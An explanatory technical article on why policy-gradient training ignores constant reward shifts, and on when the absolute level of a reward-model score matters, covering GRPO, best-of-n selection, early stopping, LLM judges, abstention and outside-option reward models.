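# When the absolute level of a reward matters, although policy-gradient training ignores constant shifts

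## Why policy-gradient training ignores a constant shift in reward

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by scoring its outputs. A rule gives each output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Developers of large language models use these methods after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to make the model more helpful or better at reasoning.

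Adding ten points to the reward for every answer to a question leaves the answers' ranking and the gaps between them unchanged. Policy-gradient methods, the algorithms developers most often use to train language models on rewards, produce the same expected result before and after such a shift. But the shift can change other decisions based on the same scores. For example, a filter that shows users only answers scoring above 5 will let more through after the ten-point gain, although no answer has improved. This difference is easy to overlook because one set of scores often serves both purposes.

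### Policies, rewards and reward models

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes a language model as a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A reward function $R(x,y)$ measures the quality of the response with a single number. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward over prompts and the responses that the policy itself generates.

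For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. Open-ended tasks have no such program, so developers usually train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number meant to track quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, a language model with an added layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a score. The reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. It can then supply the reward for reinforcement learning or support best-of-n sampling, in which a system samples *n* responses to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

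### Subtracting a baseline

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. It samples a response, computes the direction in which the model's parameters $\theta$ would have to move to make that response more likely, and multiplies this direction by the reward. Averaged over many samples, the update is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

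In practice, almost everyone subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward before the update. The baseline is chosen without looking at the response being scored. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), another textbook, describes it as a reference point. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it determines the response's weight in the update. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled response, and a negative one lowers it.

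It may seem that moving the reference point should change what the model learns. It does not, and the proof takes one line. The baseline adds a term $-b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi]$ to the expected update. The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \pi / \pi$, and taking the expectation multiplies each response by its probability $\pi$, so the two factors of $\pi$ cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

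The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of that sum is zero. No change of parameters can make every response more likely at once, so a push that applies equally to all of them cancels out. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits the result to Williams.

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward has the same effect as using a baseline of $-c$, so the constant also vanishes from the expected update. This holds even if the constant differs between prompts, because the sum in the proof runs over responses to a single prompt. A global offset is one constant added to every score on every prompt, while a per-prompt offset is a constant shared by all responses to one prompt that may differ between prompts.

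A constant shift in reward can make individual updates much noisier without changing their average. Suppose a policy chooses between a good answer with reward 1 and a bad answer with reward 0, each with probability one half. A single parameter controls the choice, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the good answer and −0.5 for the bad one. The two possible updates are 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Adding 100 to both rewards changes the updates to 50.5 and −50. Their average is still 0.25, but any single update is now almost entirely noise. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5, the mean reward, from the original rewards makes both updates exactly 0.25.

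Baselines exist to reduce this noise. The mean reward is a natural choice, but Han and Hu point out that it minimises the variance only if reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the gradient. That condition tends to fail in language models, because longer responses have larger gradients and length often correlates with reward.

### Group-mean advantages

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the dominant algorithm for this kind of training, uses a learned network to estimate the expected reward and takes its baseline from that estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the developers of the DeepSeek models introduced in 2024, does without the extra network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline:

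$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the core of the algorithm as REINFORCE with this baseline. It follows from the formula that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, and that a group in which all responses earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update, whether they all succeeded or all failed.

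The group mean includes the reward of the response it is subtracted from, so it breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on that response. Han and Hu show that this is harmless. A baseline that averages only the *other* responses satisfies the rule, and the group-mean update is always $(G-1)/G$ times the update with that baseline. With eight responses the factor is 7/8, and adjusting the learning rate compensates for it.

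Subtracting the group mean also removes a constant offset from every sampled group, whereas a fixed baseline removes its effect only in expectation. If every reward in the group rises by $c$, the mean rises by $c$ too, so the advantage $(r_i + c) - (\bar r + c)$ is still $r_i - \bar r$.

Many implementations also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the scale of the rewards as well as their level. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a group of one success and three failures. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. With rewards of 1, −1, −1, −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.866. Both schemes give the success an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a developer who chose −1 to deter wrong answers gets no more deterrence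 than with 0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of penalty doesn't matter as long as it preserves the ranking of the rewards. This is true for two reward levels, but with three or more, the gaps between levels must also keep their proportions. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that in groups of two the advantages depend only on which response scored higher. That response gets +1 and the other gets −1, unless they tie.

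The invariance extends from single updates to the policy that training aims at. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y')/\beta\right)},$$

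where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A per-prompt offset $c(x)$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, and drops out. The optimal policy is the same, although its expected reward is higher or lower.

### Conditions on the result

The offset must not depend on the response. Adding ten points to every response meets this condition, but adding them only to responses longer than 500 words creates a new reward, and the policy will learn to write longer responses.

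With a fixed baseline, the result also holds only in expectation. A constant shift can greatly change individual updates, as the example with the offset of 100 showed, and these changes may not average out over the finite number of updates in a training run.

The last condition is that the data come from the current policy, which is often not the case in large training systems. Han and Hu note that the software that generates responses and the software that updates the model can assign different probabilities to the same text, even with identical parameters. They also note that the algorithm may use responses generated by an earlier version of the model. The standard correction weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. These ratios can span several orders of magnitude for long responses, so developers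 cap them. With capped ratios, the weighted gradients no longer average to zero, so a constant baseline changes the expected update.

The remaining effect can have a definite direction. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that, for one capped update, a positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic, while a negative baseline discourages it from raising any response's probability beyond the cap. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that a constant shift in the baseline can act as pessimism, meaning caution about responses that are rare in the available data. Both results are about shifting the baseline while the rewards stay fixed. If the rewards shift and the baseline is a group mean recomputed from them, the offset still cancels, wherever the responses came from, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every reward.

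If a task's length varies, however, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change what the policy learns. The total added depends on how long the task runs, so the constant encourages prolonging the task if it is positive and cutting it short if it is negative.

### The offset that comparisons leave undetermined

Training discards the level of the reward. For reward models trained on comparisons, the data never fixed that level in the first place.

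The usual statistical model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response is preferred depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If two responses score 2 and 1, the model gives the first a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, as do −8 and −9.

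Zhao states the general result that adding any function of the prompt, $c(x)$, to the reward $r(x,y)$ changes neither the probabilities nor the fit to the data. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Collecting more comparisons of this kind does not help determine $c(x)$, because it cancels in those as well.

Other uses of the Bradley–Terry model have a milder form of the problem. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) considers a single set of items in which any two can be compared, so requiring the scores to sum to zero is enough to determine them uniquely. A reward model needs a separate constraint of this kind for each prompt. The constraint is also only a convention, so a score of zero does not mean that a response is acceptable.

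Whether training fixes a reward model's offset depends more on the type of label than on the label's accuracy. Some developers build their comparisons by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still classes the result as a Bradley–Terry model, and the offset can still take any value. A model trained on individual answers labelled correct or incorrect instead outputs a probability for each answer alone, so adding a constant to the underlying score would change that probability and worsen the fit.

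A trained reward model outputs a particular reward level on each prompt. That level may be informative, but training on comparisons does not guarantee that it is.

### Two prompts with the same scores

Suppose a model writes three summaries of a short news article, all good enough to use. It also writes three answers to a question about the safe dose of a medicine for a small child, all dangerously wrong, though some are further off than others. On the true scale of quality, zero is the acceptability floor, the level below which a response should not be used whatever the alternatives. The reward model has perfectly learned the gaps between responses to the same prompt, and its offsets happen to give both sets of responses the same scores.

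| | News summary | Medicine dose |
|---|---|---|
| True quality (floor at 0) | 5, 4, 3 | −1, −2, −3 |
| Reward-model scores | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Group mean | 1 | 1 |
| Advantages | +1, 0, −1 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Best-of-three choice | first response | first response |
| Acceptable responses | three | none |

Training treats the two prompts identically. It makes the best summary more likely and the worst less likely, and it also makes the least dangerous dose more likely. Best-of-three returns the first response to each prompt. Both procedures work correctly by their own standard, since the first response is better than the other two in each case.

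Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, analyse the same pattern in GRPO with graded rewards. A failed response receives a positive advantage whenever its reward is above its group's average, which they say is common early in training and on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. A pass/fail reward avoids the problem, because three failures earn equal rewards and produce no update. For graded rewards, they propose setting the baseline to the group mean or a correctness threshold, whichever is higher. With true qualities of −1, −2 and −3 and a threshold of zero, the advantages on the medicine prompt become −1, −2 and −3, and every wrong dose is pushed down. The summaries keep their advantages of +1, 0 and −1. Garg and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to judge solutions to coding and mathematics problems. Models trained on coding with this baseline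 did better on mathematics than models trained on coding with GRPO, and models trained on mathematics with it likewise did better on coding than their GRPO counterparts.

The derivation above limits what this remedy can do. On a prompt where every group falls below the threshold, the clipped baseline is a constant, so it does not change the expected update. If the policy gives the three doses equal probability, advantages of −1, −2 and −3 raise the probability of the first dose and lower that of the third by the same amounts, on average, as advantages of +1, 0 and −1. The least bad dose still gains probability because the three probabilities must sum to one. On such prompts the benefit must therefore come from the effects of finite sampling. A real model has far more than three possible responses, and negative weights on everything in a small group move probability towards responses outside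 the group, some of which may be correct.

Clipping also requires a score whose absolute level is meaningful. Garg and colleagues say the choice of threshold is inherently open, because a threshold is needed when the reward is poorly calibrated, meaning poorly tied to observed outcomes. No threshold would work for the reward-model scores in the table, because any threshold that rejects all three doses also rejects all three summaries.

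### Which offsets matter to which decisions

Whether an offset can change a decision depends on what the decision compares.

| The decision compares | Global offset | Per-prompt offset |
|---|---|---|
| Scored responses to one prompt | cancels | cancels |
| Scored responses across prompts | cancels | matters |
| A score with a fixed number or an unscored alternative | matters, unless the number is refitted | matters |

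Best-of-n sampling and group-mean advantages compare scored responses to the same prompt, so the result does not change if a constant is added to every score, even if that constant differs between prompts. These procedures do not need the absolute level of the score, so it does not matter to them that comparison data leave it undetermined.

Pooled selection keeps the highest-scoring responses from a pool that spans many prompts, for instance to build a training set. Suppose a developer keeps the three highest-scoring of the six responses in the example. If the reward model had scored each response to the medicine prompt three points higher, at 5, 4 and 3, the developer would keep all three wrong doses and no summaries. That reward model would fit the comparison data exactly as well as the original. But raising all six scores by three points would not change their order.

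Global and per-prompt offsets can both change which responses pass a fixed cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 passes two responses on each prompt. After a global offset of 1, the scores are 3, 2 and 1, and all six responses pass. Moving the cutoff to 1.5 restores the earlier result, so a developer can correct for a global offset by refitting the cutoff whenever the reward model changes. Refitting one shared cutoff doesn't correct for per-prompt offsets, however, and on these scores any shared cutoff passes as many wrong doses as good summaries.

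The same difficulty arises when the reward model has not scored the alternative to a response. A developer may prefer returning no answer, asking the user a question or keeping last month's model in service to giving a poor response. To compare a response with any of these, the developer must either assign the alternative a score, which amounts to choosing a cutoff, or include rejection as an option in the comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that routing requests between systems and blocking unsafe output both require an additional calibration layer to convert Bradley–Terry scores into probabilities, because a single score has no meaning as a probability.

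One product feature can involve more than one of these comparisons. For example, a system might sample eight answers and show the best one only if it is good enough. The system picks the best answer by comparing the eight with one another, so no offset can change its choice. It then compares that answer with a standard, and either offset can change the result.

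## The case that comparisons within a prompt are enough

A system that samples eight answers and shows the best one only if it is good enough uses its reward model both to rank the answers and to check the best one against a standard. On one view, ranking is the model's proper job and the check is a distraction. Reward models are mostly used to compare responses to a single prompt. Group-mean training and best-of-n sampling both use them this way, as does a solver that makes many attempts at a mathematics problem and submits the highest-scoring one. None of these systems needs to compare a news summary with an answer about medicine. On this view, a developer who tries to make scores comparable across prompts is improving something the system never uses, and would do better to work on distinguishing close candidates.

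Pangpang Liu, Shi and Sun give similar advice in a 2026 survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They recommend either fixing a reward model's level by convention or interpreting only its rankings, because comparisons don't determine the level.

### Selection rules that ignore the offset

As the previous section showed, an offset cannot change which response best-of-n returns. The same is true of any other change that preserves the order of a prompt's scores, such as doubling them or squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1.

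A developer who is building training data may want a varied set of good responses instead of the single best one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, adapted an older statistical technique for this purpose. Their target is the optimal policy from the previous section, with $Z(x)$ standing for the sum over all responses in its denominator. They draw samples from the reference policy and accept each one with a probability proportional to the ratio between the two policies. They scale this probability so that the candidate with the largest ratio is certain to pass:

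$$P(\text{accept } y) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\,/\,Z(x)}{\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)\,/\,Z(x)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the best score among the candidates that remain. The method is practical only because the sum $Z(x)$ cancels, since nobody can compute it for a language model. A per-prompt offset cancels too, because it shifts $r$ and $r_{\max}$ by the same amount. With $\beta = 0.5$, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.14 and 0.02, and so do scores of 102, 101 and 100.

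The parameter $\beta$ reflects how much the developer trusts the reward model. As it approaches zero, only the highest-scoring response passes, and Liu and colleagues point out that keeping the top few of n samples is this special case. As it grows very large, every response passes. They sampled 64 candidates per prompt with $\beta = 0.5$ and kept eight. Models trained on pairs of these responses did better than models trained with two earlier methods, according to a reward model, a language model grader, and human raters.

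Their set-up also shows how arbitrary the level of a score can be. Their reward model takes two responses and outputs the probability that the first is better. To score a single response, they compared it with a baseline response, which they picked at random from the reference policy's output and gave a score of zero. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a different baseline would shift every score on the prompt by the same amount without changing any acceptance probability.

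### Stopping early at a percentile

Deciding when to stop sampling looks like a harder case for this view. Best-of-n always generates n responses, even if the second is already excellent. The obvious way to save computation is to stop once a response is good enough, which seems to require an absolute standard.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, reject a fixed reward threshold because score ranges vary too much from prompt to prompt. They generated 960 responses to each of 100 prompts and found that the median score differed widely between prompts. The same threshold might stop the sampler immediately on one prompt and never on another. They instead set the benchmark at a percentile of each prompt's score distribution, usually the 99th.

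Their stopping rule comes from the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A searcher pays a cost $c$ to open each box, finds a random prize $v$ inside, and keeps the best prize found. When all the boxes are alike, the searcher should stop once the best prize reaches a level $\tau$, the fair cap, at which the expected gain from one more box equals its cost:

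$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(v - \tau,\, 0)\right] = c.$$

Suppose the prize is a response's percentile rank, from 0 to 1, and each additional response carries a penalty of 0.005 on the same scale. The expected gain is then $(1-\tau)^2/2$, which equals the penalty at $\tau = 0.9$, so the fair cap is 0.9. The sampler stops at the first response in the top tenth, which takes ten responses on average.

For a new prompt, the system does not know the score distribution in advance, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it during sampling:

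1. Generate and score responses until there are enough for a first estimate.
2. Exponentiate the scores and fit an exponential distribution to those above the median. The fit estimates how often very high scores occur on this prompt.
3. Use the fit to estimate the benchmark $\kappa$, the 99th percentile of the prompt's scores.
4. Convert each score $v$ into an "acceptance rate", $\min\left(2e^{v}/(e^{v}+e^{\kappa}),\, 1\right)$.
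5. Compute the fair cap for acceptance rates, given the cost of one more response.
6. If the best response so far reaches the cap, return it. Otherwise generate another response and go back to step 2.

A response at or above the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 1. The rate falls to 0.54 one point below the benchmark and to 0.24 two points below. The algorithm uses confidence bounds in steps 3 and 5, so it samples longer when its estimates are uncertain. In a simpler variant, the developer chooses a target rate instead of a cost. With a target of 0.9, the algorithm stops within about 0.2 points of the benchmark.

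Adding a constant to every score raises $\kappa$ by the same amount. The acceptance rate depends only on the gap between $v$ and $\kappa$, so the sampler stops at the same response. Kalayci and colleagues tested the target variant on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. For targets of 0.75 and above, the variant matched the acceptance rate of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer responses.

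Generating responses one at a time saves computation but makes users wait, because a server can generate many responses in parallel. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, therefore allow at most two batches. They also replace the acceptance rate with the percentile rank itself, the probability that a fresh response to the same prompt would score lower. If the best response so far has rank $u$, the expected improvement from $N$ more responses is

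$$\mathrm{EI}(u, N) = \frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

Ten more responses improve the best response's expected rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.41 if the best so far is average, and by 0.04 if it is already at the 90th percentile. The system generates a first batch, estimates the rank of the best response and records how long the batch took. For each possible size of a second batch, it takes the expected improvement and subtracts a penalty for the extra responses and the expected wait. It draws the batch with the largest net gain, or stops if no size gives a positive net gain. A slow first batch predicts a slow second one, so the system stops at a lower rank when the server is busy.

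Jacobson and colleagues simulated this rule on stored scores and averaged the results over 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. With no penalty for waiting, the rule matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer responses. With each prompt's exact score distribution, it would have needed 25.0% fewer. In a simulation where a second of waiting counted as much as 100 responses and larger batches took proportionally longer, the rule reduced the combined total of responses and waiting by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that did not use the measured delay. When batch size did not affect the delay, neither version reduced the total.

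### Testing a scorer on the choices it has to make

If developers use a scorer to choose among responses to the same prompt, they should test how well it makes those choices. Many instead compute one correlation between its scores and trusted labels across a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this correlation can be misleading.

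Landesberg tested an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses, instead of a trained reward model. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100. The 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and each had four candidate responses. Three came from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the fourth from a larger Llama model, so the candidates were often close in quality. The responses already had reference labels between 0 and 1, which Landesberg treated as the truth.

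Across all responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels. The correlation fell to 0.27 once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both the scores and the labels. In best-of-4 selection, the judge picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick.

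The two correlations differ because most of the variation is between prompts, which accounts for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Some prompts drew good responses from every model and others drew poor ones, and the judge could partly tell these prompts apart. This raises the overall correlation but does not help the judge choose among responses to the same prompt, because the prompt's average score cancels when they are compared. A judge that gave every response its prompt's average label would reach an overall correlation of 0.9, the square root of 0.81, but would have to choose among those responses at random.

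Correcting the level of the scores did not improve selection either. Landesberg recalibrated five judges with curves that can stretch the scale but never reverse the order of two scores. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Before this correction, all five judges had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, so a strong judge can do well on both measures.

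GPT-5 struggled partly because it used only about 20 distinct scores, which left two-thirds of the pairs tied. Landesberg therefore also showed it two responses side by side and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The recovery figures are inflated because the set included 500 easy pairs, each with one deliberately unhelpful response. In two smaller tests with four candidates, where the judge compared every pair, direct comparison did worse than scoring each response separately.

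| Test | Judge | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best-of-4, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best-of-4, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Landesberg's study is good evidence that accurate levels do not make a good selector, but it does not show that levels are useless. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right measure for comparing whole models across many prompts. A judge whose scores identify the prompts that drew only poor responses also provides information that a system could use to withhold an answer. However, the judge in the study graded on an absolute scale, so the study does not show whether the levels of a reward model trained on comparisons carry similar information.

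### Good for this prompt, but not good enough

The three answers about a child's medicine in the earlier example were all dangerously wrong, and a percentile cannot show this. If every dose the model suggests is wrong, the dose at the 99th percentile is also wrong, yet Kalayci and colleagues' formula gives it an acceptance rate of 1. They describe this rate as an approximation of the probability that a user accepts the response, which can only be right on prompts where the model's best responses are acceptable. Rejection sampling has the same limitation because it always accepts the least bad dose, which has the score $r_{\max}$.

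Percentiles also don't show how much further sampling could gain. Jacobson and colleagues observe that hard prompts deserve more computation than easy ones, but percentile ranks run evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt. A sampler that knows the distribution and stops at 0.9 will therefore draw ten responses on average whether the prompt is easy or hopeless, and any variation around that average comes from luck. They acknowledge a version of this problem for rewards that are comparable across prompts, such as accuracy in mathematics, where using ranks optimises relative performance on each prompt and using the raw reward would optimise average accuracy.

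Drawing more samples can increase false acceptances. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that these more than doubled under ordinary best-of-n as n rose from 1 to 32. If the score were perfect, extra samples could only improve the best response, so the increase must come from errors in the score. A larger sample contains more unacceptable responses that the score might overrate. Rho and Lee's remedy is to let human raters reject all the responses they are shown, which gives the score a zero point.

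### Declining as one more candidate

Defenders of within-prompt comparison can answer this objection without adding a cutoff. They can include "I can't answer this" among the candidates and have the reward model score it too. Suppose the three doses in the medicine question score 2, 1 and 0 and declining scores 3, while declining scores −1 on the news article. Best-of-n then selects "I can't answer this" for the medicine question and the best summary for the news article. If an offset adds ten points to every score on the medicine question, declining still wins, by 13 to 12.

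The reward model has to learn the score for declining from data, and comparisons between attempted answers contain no information about it. The training set therefore needs comparisons between declining and an attempted answer to the same prompt, and declining must win some and lose others. If it always lost, training would push its score below that of every answer, and if it always won, the system would never answer anything.

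Standard benchmarks are a poor source of such comparisons. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that none of the four it examines rewards declining, so attempting an answer never has a lower expected reward than declining. On multiple-choice questions, even a random guess does better on average. Comparisons built from these scores would therefore never favor declining.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built the missing kind of data for legal questions. They took 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave each one six sets of retrieved passages, only three of which contained the passage that supports the answer. Four language models responded to each question with each set, and a fifth model labelled the responses. When the supporting passage was present, an attempted answer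 beat a refusal, and the labels for faithfulness, correctness and completeness decided between attempts. When the passage was absent, any refusal beat any attempt. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner, and the researchers discarded the rest as ties.

Models without special training did little better than chance on these pairs. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, preferred the right response 59.3% of the time, and training on the legal pairs raised this only to 61.9%. The main obstacle was that refusals are usually much shorter than answers, so a model's score can reflect length instead of whether the evidence supports an answer. Franzone and colleagues rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the preferred responses in length and structure. Training on the rewritten pairs together with general-purpose ones raised accuracy to 84.9% across all kinds of pairs, not only those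 with a refusal. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether a complete system would then decline at the right times.

This remedy prevents offsets from affecting the decision, but it still needs an acceptability floor. Someone has to judge for each prompt whether a given answer is better than none. Franzone and colleagues used their rule about missing passages to make this judgement. The reward model then represents the floor as the score of one candidate.

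Large samples remain a danger even when declining is added as a candidate. Suppose an unacceptable answer outscores declining 5% of the time, independently of the other answers. A system that generates one unacceptable answer will wrongly show it in 5% of cases. If it generates eight, at least one will outscore declining in 34% of cases, and if it generates 32, in 81%. A reward model that ranks refusals well against single answers can therefore fail in best-of-n, and a developer can find this out only by checking labelled outcomes at the n that the system uses.

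## The case for building a zero into the score

When a refusal is one of the candidates, as at the end of the previous section, the reward model scores it like any other text, so its length and wording affect the score. An alternative that needs no refusal text is to let raters reject every response they see. Training gives this choice, called the outside option, a fixed score of zero. The sign of a response's score then shows whether it is better or worse than nothing. A system that samples eight answers can still rank them by score, and it can also check whether the highest score is positive before showing anything.

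### Letting raters reject every response

Some preference datasets have already offered raters this choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses on a six-step scale. It added a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs too bad to be worth ranking, and then excluded those ratings from the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the option but removed every sample on which even one rater had used it, leaving 40,476 samples. These exclusions make sense for data meant to teach ranking, because a rater who rejects both responses does not reveal which is better. But they also remove the only ratings that could show where acceptable quality begins.

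Rho and Lee train on such ratings instead. They adapt a model of choice from economics that includes an outside option, which is usually to buy nothing. A rater sees $J$ responses to a prompt $x$ and either picks one or takes the outside option of rejecting them all, whichever has the highest value. The value of response $y_i$ is a fixed part $\tilde R(x,y_i)$ plus a random error, and the value of rejecting them all is $C(x)$ plus a random error. $C(x)$ depends on the prompt because people are stricter about answers to factual questions than about poems.

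If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a standard choice in this field, the probability of picking response $y_i$ is

$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{\tilde R(x,y_i)}}{e^{C(x)} + \sum_j e^{\tilde R(x,y_j)}} = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}, \qquad R(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - C(x).$$

The second form comes from dividing the numerator and the denominator by $e^{C(x)}$. The rater rejects everything with probability $1/(1 + \sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)})$. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

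$$R(x,y_i) = \log \frac{P(y_i)}{P(\text{reject all})}.$$

The normalised reward $R$ is therefore the log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting them all. Rho and Lee train the reward model to output $R$ directly by maximising the likelihood of the raters' choices, so they never have to estimate $C(x)$.

This fixes the per-prompt offset that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. Adding a constant to $R$ for every response to a prompt does not change the 1 in the denominator, so it lowers the predicted rate of rejection and worsens the fit to the data. The news summaries and medicine doses from the first section show the difference. Their true qualities were 5, 4 and 3 for the summaries and −1, −2 and −3 for the doses. If those numbers are values of $R$, raters who see all three responses to a prompt will choose as follows:

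| Rater's choice | News summary | Medicine dose |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 66.2% | 23.7% |
| Second response | 24.4% | 8.7% |
| Third response | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| None of them | 0.4% | 64.4% |

On both prompts, about 67% of the raters who pick a response pick the first one, so comparisons could not distinguish the prompts. The prompts do differ in the last row of the table.

The reward model can still get the level wrong on a new prompt, where it has to predict from the text how demanding raters would be. But more ratings can now reduce this error.

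*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) used rejections in this way before Rho and Lee did. Voters on Chatbot Arena can declare a tie in which both answers are bad, and the paper uses these votes to estimate how strong each language model is on a given prompt. It adds an imaginary "bad" model with a strength of zero, so that a strong model is less likely to receive such a vote. The resulting scores reflect the absolute quality of models rather than individual answers, so they could help a system decide which model to send a prompt to, but not whether to show a particular answer.

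### What a score of zero measures

Raters who can either accept or reject a single response would accept one with a score of zero half the time. That may be a reasonable standard for a news summary, but it is too low for advice about a child's medicine. A developer who wants 95% of raters to prefer the response to nothing needs a score of at least 2.94, the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05. The score also reflects only what raters notice. If most of them cannot recognise a dangerous dose, a response that recommends one will receive a positive score.

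The position of the zero also depends on which responses raters see together. Independent errors imply Luce's axiom, which states that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Suppose half of all raters would accept a certain response, so its score should be zero. If they see it next to a close paraphrase, the model predicts that only a third will reject both, because it assumes that raters' errors on the two versions are independent. But someone who dislikes one version will usually dislike the other, so about half will still reject both. To fit that rate, training has to give each version a score of −0.69, which wrongly marks a borderline response as unacceptable.

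Rho and Lee call the independence assumption a tolerable approximation for responses to a single prompt but accept that correlated responses would need a richer model. The assumption may be weakest in the most common case, because two samples from one language model are often similar. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Luce's axiom fails in Chatbot Arena when the competing models are related. Accounting for shared lineage improved predictions 4 to 20 times as much on votes between related models as on votes overall. This evidence is indirect because it concerns related models, not rejections of similar responses.

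Asking about each response separately avoids the problem. Annotators for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user's preferences, marked all the acceptable replies to each request instead of picking one. They could also mark a case as uncertain, which separated "I can't tell" from "none of these is acceptable", two answers that a single reject button can mix up. Separate labels also cover every reply, whereas a rater who picks one of two replies does not reveal whether the other was acceptable.

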